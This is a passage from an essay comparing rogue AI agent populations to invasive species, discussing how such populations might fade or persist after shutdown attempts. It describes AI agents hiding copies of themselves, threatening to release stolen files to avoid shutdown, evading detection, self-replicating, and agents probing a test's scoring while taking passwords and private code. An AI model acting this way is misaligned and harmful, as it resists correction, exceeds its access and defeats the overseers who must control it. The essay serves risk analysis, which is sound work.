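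Boudry also draws an analogy with nature, where parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. That is true of species with a long shared history, but the exceptions are often invaders, such as the rosy wolf snail in the Society Islands. An AI population would also have no shared history with its victims. Boudry acknowledges one exception, the large mammals that early humans hunted to extinction, and replies that rogue AI would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people. That defense depends on how good the well-behaved systems are, and evidence from parasites and predators can't settle that.

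### Agents that can plan

An AI agent that expected to be shut down could hide copies of itself, set programs to run later or threaten to release stolen files if anyone interfered. Such deliberate preparation could make the damage after a collapse worse than anything in the ecological record, because a species can't foresee its own decline. Acacia seeds, for example, survive in the soil because of natural selection, not planning.

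Planning could also limit the damage. Invasive species sometimes destroy the food or habitat they depend on, but an AI agent might recognise that it needs working power stations and leave them alone. An agent that wanted to avoid attention would have reason to do little visible harm. Defenders might even be able to bargain with AI agents, which is impossible with invasive animals.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that present AI systems have no lasting drives. Their so-called goals are narrow targets that depend on the task, and a model does nothing unless someone prompts it. If so, agents are unlikely to prepare revenge for a shutdown they have no stake in. But an agent with a narrow target also has no reason to protect anything outside it. The July agents were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored, and they took passwords and private code in the process. According to a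 description of a podcast about the attack, reproduced on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the agents failed to consider how humans would react. In that case, at least, the harm was a by-product of poor foresight.

A rogue AI population's ability to plan widens the range of outcomes. A cautious population might do less lasting damage than an invasive species would, and a malicious one might do much more. Records of biological invasions can't show which is more likely.

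### A fade that hides survivors

A fall in the number of detected agents may not mean that fewer are running. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Suppose 1,000 agents are running and defenders detect half of them. If the agents get better at hiding and defenders then detect only 5%, the count falls from 500 to 50, an apparent 90% collapse, even though all 1,000 are still running.

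*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in which the players shut down a rogue AI worldwide, even unplugging the servers. Doing this properly took them a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. The players lost, but the result reflects what they and the organisers thought plausible, so it is not evidence about how often this would happen. Still, a real shutdown might have the same gap.

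If active copies survive, the population has not fully faded, and any harm they cause later is not damage left by a vanished population. The possibility of undetected copies still strengthens the case for caution, because finding no active copies would not show that the danger had passed.

The threshold model suggests that with a threshold of 463, a remnant of 100 active agents would continue to decline. If those agents switched to a better AI model, so that a group of 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would drop to about 90 and the remnant would start to grow. It would then resemble a sleeper population, except that the trigger would be an improvement in the agents rather than a change in the weather. Dormant copies are even harder to deal with, because a file that isn't running uses no power and sends no messages, which leaves defenders little to detect.

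If rogue agents run on a publicly available model, removing every copy of it would not be a sensible aim, because thousands of people might be using the same model for ordinary work. In a bust, the running agents would disappear, along with their instructions, notes and stolen access, but anyone with suitable hardware could start the model again. In some of the replication tests by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded a fresh copy of the model from Hugging Face instead of transferring their own.

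### Who uses the ecological comparison

The most prominent ecological argument about AI is *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026 by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in open environments and human control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as experiments with very simple digital organisms have done, and they recommend controls on replication. TechRadar made the invasion comparison in its headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

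Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use ecology differently in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, deriving three measurable indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Rana and Singh (2026) also call for measurement in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction drawn by Müller and colleagues useful, but difficult to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

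Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disputes that it is close. In a paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich, he compared today's AI systems to domesticated animals, because companies and customers favour helpful and obedient ones. Müller and colleagues object that breeders selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether people can control a cow. Developers select AI for intelligence, which they say might affect control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control.

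They also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. To Müller and colleagues, this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry compares it to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan, and says that even a criminal who modifies a model for hacking is a breeder with bad intentions. Their disagreement depends on whether copies ever reproduce without a person choosing them. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites the replication tests as opening the way to uncontrolled evolution. But a person started each test and wrote the instructions, so the tests show that models can replicate, not that selection has begun.

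The dispute has little bearing on whether a rogue AI population could leave irreversible harm after it fades, because none of the four premises requires AI systems to evolve. For example, domesticated agents that stayed exactly as their developer trained them could publish a hospital's records by mistake.

Another objection is that people who argue from invasions pick the notorious ones, such as the brown tree snake on Guam. This is a fair objection to claims about how often damage lasts, since many ecosystems recover at least partly, as some of the Wisconsin lakes did. But one extinction is enough to show that permanent harm is possible, and the argument about AI would stand even if every invaded ecosystem had recovered.

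Both sides of the exchange in *PNAS* refer to irreversible harm when discussing whether to act before a disaster. Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration on preventing "serious or irreversible damage". Boudry distrusts this precautionary principle, because excessive caution about nuclear power and vaccines has itself caused deaths, but allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve an exception. Neither side discusses what would follow a rogue AI population's decline, and the published abstract of *The Ecology of AI Risk* doesn't mention decline either.

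Crawley and Tanaka model decline only as the alternative to takeoff, and they don't consider what a shrinking population does as it declines. Their example implies that it could do a lot. Suppose 400 agents are running, slightly below the threshold of 463. They make one attempt to expand each day, double in number if it succeeds, and lose a fifth of their number each day. Under the model's equation, the population takes about 130 days to shrink to a single agent, and its members do about 24,000 days of work in that time. A safety test that checked only whether the population would grow would class it as contained.
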